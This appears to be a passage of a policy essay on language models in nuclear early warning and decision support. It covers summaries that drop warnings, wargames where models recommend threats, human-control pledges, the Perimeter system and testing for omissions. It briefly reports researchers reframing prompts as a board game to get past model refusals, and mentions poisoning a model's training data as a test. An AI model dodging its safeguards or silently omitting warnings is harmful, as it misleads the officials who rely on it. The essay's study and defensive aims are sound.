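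Lee and colleagues also cite research in which summaries of opinions strengthened the majority view and weakened the minority one, which supports the concern about disagreement between analysts. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that models favour information according to its position in the text, so the order of the reports may matter too. No experiment seems to have directly tested whether a model carries an earlier summary's label forward.

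Even a moderate loss of warnings would matter in a crisis. If a summary dropped half of the warnings from the monitor in the earlier crisis example, the share of changes missed would rise from 20% to 60%. After a normal report, the chance that a change had occurred would then be 13% instead of 4.8%, the same increase that enemy deception caused.

Several layers of summary make the loss worse. If each layer has a 70% chance of keeping an unusual report, the report has a 34% chance of remaining after three layers. A missile submarine's crew would receive information that had passed through several layers, because the broadcast can carry little data and staff ashore must condense what they send. The crew could not safely ask for the original reports.

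Asking for a summary that kept caveats and comparisons cut the share of changed judgements about filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. Having software compare summaries from two models and check their differences against the source cut it to 19.5%, still well above the 7% from rereading.

Another remedy is software that searches for omissions directly, as *OmitEHR* (2026) describes for summaries of hospital records. The software uses doctors' past summaries to estimate how likely a doctor would be to include each sentence of the record, then checks whether the new summary covers it. In nuclear warning, this method could overlook the most important signs. If no past summary had mentioned officers' families, the software might rate the families' departure as unimportant.

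### Objections to the simulations

A simulated leader faces no consequences, which is a good reason not to use these games to predict what presidents would do. The objection is weaker when the games are used to study advice, because a language model advising a real president would not face the consequences either.

Prompts also shape the results. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models could not ask for more information or propose private talks. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis prompts, models chose it in 19% of their answers. These limits make the exact percentages unreliable, but sensitivity to prompts is also a problem for decision support, since staff in a crisis would word their questions differently too.

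The strongest objection is that a government would build and supervise its own tool differently, perhaps by giving it classified documents, restricting it to particular tasks and having officers check its output. Jensen and colleagues accept that such a system might behave differently and recommend testing it separately. Officers should catch an alarming recommendation more easily than an omission from a summary, because they cannot see the report that was left out.

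None of this shows whether models are better or worse than people. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same scenarios. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes one way to compare them, by giving models the same briefings and options as people in training simulations.

### The case for using models

A language model may be more useful for questioning an assessment than for making one. After the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted analysts to set out every plausible explanation in full. A small staff may not have time to do this in a crisis. A model could quickly draft the best case that an exercise is genuine and the best case that it is cover for an attack, then list the evidence that would distinguish them. Mistakes in these drafts would do less harm than mistakes in a single summary, because the analysts would still have the original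 reports and would expect some of the drafts to be wrong.

Li and colleagues found that models reasoned more reliably about economic and logistical constraints than about ambiguous politics. A model might therefore be better at judging whether an army has enough fuel to invade than whether its leader intends to.

Models might also make leaders less hasty. The scholars Holmes and Wheeler argue that a machine's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an adversary and find opportunities for restraint. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind a machine's recommendations. Such a delay helps if it leads someone to check the evidence, but is harmful if an attack is under way that the leaders' forces cannot survive.

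Because the models' answers are inconsistent, staff could ask the same question several times and show leaders all the answers. If some answers recommended restraint and others a nuclear threat, leaders would know not to rely on any one of them. The share of answers that agree would not measure the probability of an attack, because answers can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

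## Rules on human control of nuclear weapons

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have all promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. These promises mostly concern the decision to launch, so a leader who made that decision personally would not break them, even if the decision relied on a report that wrongly showed conditions as normal.

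### What governments have promised

The usual shorthand for these promises is a "human in the loop". Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select the targets and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the system but does not have to approve its actions. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the official wording.

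| Statement | Key wording | Applies to | Reaches beyond the launch decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Britain | Not clearly |
| Joint working paper, August 2022 | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Britain, France, United States | Yes, if read broadly |
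| Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | United States, China | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | United States | No |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | India | Unclear |
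| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | United States | Yes, if read broadly |
| Russian report to the same conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Russia | Unclear |

None of these is a treaty, and none provides for inspection. Only section 1638 is part of a law, and it is a statement of policy that sets no test for a system to pass. The Trump administration's 2026 report largely repeats what the Biden administration wrote in 2022, so the American promise has remained in place through a change of government. A later president could still drop it without breaking any agreement.

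The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea includes the wording of the 2022 joint paper. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, as did Britain, France and the United States. Governments have also sent the United Nations their views on military AI in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239. Pakistan urged all nuclear-weapon states to accept human control over nuclear use. Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but that is also a reason to define them.

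The Biden–Xi understanding calls for human control of the launch decision, but a leader could keep that control and still read a machine's recommendation first. The understanding is therefore narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, which is how Messmer (2025) describes it in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapon systems at their September 2026 summit. The two governments announced an AI dialogue that month, but it is not yet clear whether it will cover nuclear command.

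### How far "informing" reaches

The scope of the 2022 joint paper depends on how broadly "informing" is read. A broad reading would cover warning displays and intelligence summaries, because both inform a president's decision. Even that reading probably excludes a submarine's patrol plan or sonar display, because few officials would call either critical to a decision on nuclear use. The three governments could settle the question by listing the actions they mean, but Su and colleagues found that no state had fully done so.

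The statements also contain little about the steps before nuclear use. An adversary may see and respond to bombers starting their engines or extra submarines going to sea, even though neither step is a decision to use nuclear weapons.

A broad reading would still require only that a person take part. If an officer signed every AI-written summary before it went to the president, a person would have helped to inform the decision, but the signature would not restore a report that the software had left out. People also make mistakes when they are fully in control, as they were when the British submarine nearly hit the ferry in 2018 and when Israel's leaders misjudged the silence of their listening devices in 1973.

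The debate over autonomous conventional weapons has produced more useful wording. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 UN report in which states considered it necessary for people to have "sufficient information" about a weapon system and the conditions in which it operates. Operators should also be able to change the system's objectives and interrupt it. For nuclear warning, "sufficient information" could mean that every display must show when its sensors last took a reading. No nuclear-armed state is known to have accepted such a rule for its nuclear forces.

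### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty. At the conference in New York in April and May 2026, the first draft of the final document called for human control over nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra (2026) describe unusually broad early support for the idea, including from the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), Switzerland and South Korea. Several governments thought the draft did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

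Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* notes that the second revision called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". The third removed this wording and mentioned only discussions of the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the wording was still missing from the fourth and last revision, which also dropped a passage on interference with command and control.

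It is not clear who was responsible. InDepthNews claims that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that all five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the text, but they do not mention human control as one of those commitments. Both accounts may be right, but the claim about Russia comes from only one outlet.

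The conference failed for a different reason. Its president did not put the final draft forward for adoption on 22 May, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. The draft contained no promise of human control, although all five nuclear powers had already made one in some form.

The failure also deprived members of a modest way to check the nuclear powers' claims. The draft would have set up in-person discussions of those powers' national reports at the next conference, due in 2031, where other governments could have asked what "in the loop" means in practice. India, Pakistan and Israel would not have had to take part because they have never joined the treaty.

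### Perimeter

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed its leaders. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

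Perimeter left the last step to an officer, so it might satisfy a loose human-in-the-loop rule. But that officer might have had no other source of information, and a lost communications link could mean either a fault or that the leadership had been killed. The system also required signs of a nuclear explosion, which made a mistake in peacetime less likely. It made retaliation more certain, which may have eased the pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

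In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Perimeter as a reason to doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promise of human control. They expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A shortage of time could also make automation appealing. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

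### A survey on automated nuclear threats

A state might also automate its launch system to make its threats more believable. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer would similarly find it harder to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments, with 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Vladimir Putin then explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. In one version he kept control of the launch, and in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected a NATO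 attack. Each member of the public read one of these versions, while the MPs read both in random order.

In the first experiment, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more opposed to crossing Russia's red line. The second experiment used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

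The MPs reacted less strongly:

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made MPs about 9 percentage points less likely to support the action the threat was meant to deter, though it did not make the threat significantly more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with one. Making the threat explicit raised opposition by 0.39 points on its own, and automation added 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the deterrent effect without giving up any control.

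The experiments measured how the targets of a threat might react, which is only indirect evidence about whether a government would automate. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would struggle to prove this, and that others might bluff. The findings show that governments may be tempted to automate, but only fairly weakly.

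An automated threat would also make monitoring errors far more dangerous. The system in the survey would launch if its sensors detected NATO strike aircraft taking part, so it would have to distinguish them from aircraft on routine flights. No officer could question the alarm the way Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

### Bans, firebreaks and shutdown switches

A ban on automated launch is the simplest proposal. Su and colleagues think it is achievable because no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be in operation yet. They would consider extending the ban to any uncrewed vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a state could not avoid it by calling the vehicle conventional. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding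 agreement that each member would also write into its own law.

Such a ban would be worthwhile, but it would not change monitoring. Two related proposals have the same limit. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation, and Su and colleagues mention a shutdown switch as a fail-safe. Both could stop a commission error, but in an omission error there is no action to block, and nobody has a reason to use the switch while the display looks normal.

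### Testing for what a system misses

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 policy memo, is more relevant because it covers early warning and decision support as well as launch. It proposes that five American defence and nuclear bodies, including STRATCOM, write a common method for assessing AI in nuclear systems, which STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply. It also proposes adding two agencies with AI expertise to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernisation.

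The method would have three main parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents false information when given data like those it would handle in service. They would watch operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the model, for example by corrupting its training data, and observe how it and its users responded. Oversight would be stricter for warning and decision support than for tasks such as modelling how warheads age.

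The second part is the most relevant to false normal reports because it tests the person and the machine together. But the memo focuses more on what software makes up than on what it leaves out, so testers would need to add a standard for false negatives, such as a maximum share of important changes that the operator and the software together may miss.

Such a standard would need many tests. A monitor would have to catch 59 changes in a row to rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 in a row to rule out one above 1%. Testers would have to simulate nearly all of these changes. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions, and a simulated crisis may differ from a real one in ways the testers don't foresee. A passing score would therefore be evidence only of how well the monitor catches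 known kinds of change.

Su and colleagues suggest that governments could enforce standards like these inside classified programmes, with stricter duties for riskier systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian ones. Ranking systems by risk would need care, because even a maintenance forecast can matter on a missile submarine. Su and colleagues also recommend that any independent review of nuclear fail-safes, like the one the United States carried out in 2022, cover failures of AI models.

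### Crisis notification

Governments could also tell each other more during a crisis. Su and colleagues propose adapting existing hotlines, such as the one between Moscow and Washington, to address risks from AI. A government could use such a hotline to explain an event that the other side's monitoring systems might misread, such as a missile submarine leaving port early to replace a damaged one.

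A notice helps only if a government preparing for war is less likely to send one than a government that is not. In the earlier example, an unscheduled sailing raised a rival's estimate of the chance that the other side was preparing for war to 20%. If a government sends an innocent explanation after 90% of harmless sailings, and a government preparing to attack sends a false one 30% of the time, the notice should lower that estimate to about 8%. If both were equally likely to send one, the estimate should stay at 20%.

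SIPRI's researchers look to older agreements as models for rules on encounters at sea. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft in 1972, and on rules about dangerous military activities in 1989. A voluntary code from 2014, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined, covers unplanned encounters in the western Pacific. Similar rules could keep underwater drones away from missile submarines, but enforcing them would be awkward, because a government that complained about a drone following one of its submarines would reveal that it had noticed the drone and confirm that a submarine was there.

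### Secrecy, verification and lost advantage

Governments keep the details of nuclear command secret because an adversary could use them to plan an attack. This secrecy makes international inspection unlikely but does not rule out domestic inspection. Kimball wants regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, along with independent audits. Auditors with security clearance could do this work without publishing anything an adversary could use.

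Verification between rivals is much harder. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program approved a message. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states would be very unlikely to share the source code, for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. Even if inspectors saw the code, the government could change it after they left. Public commitments still have some value, because if a government is caught breaking one, others will be less likely to believe its later promises.

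Some non-nuclear states object to the principle of human control. Their officials have argued in private that promising it may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this concern led the United States to leave the principle out of the version of its 2023 declaration on military AI that it asked other states to support. A government can answer the objection by stating that it opposes nuclear use whether a human or a machine decides on it, but the principle has already lost some support because of the dispute.

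The nuclear powers are more likely to worry about falling behind. A state that limits AI in its command system may fear a rival that uses AI to respond faster, and it cannot check whether the rival has accepted the same limit. These concerns are a serious obstacle to banning useful tools but a much weaker objection to testing them, because a government that learns what its own monitors miss is safer whether or not its rival does the same. Testing costs money and may delay a new system by months or years. The government would also have to guard the results closely, since an adversary could use a list of the changes the monitors miss to prepare an attack undetected.
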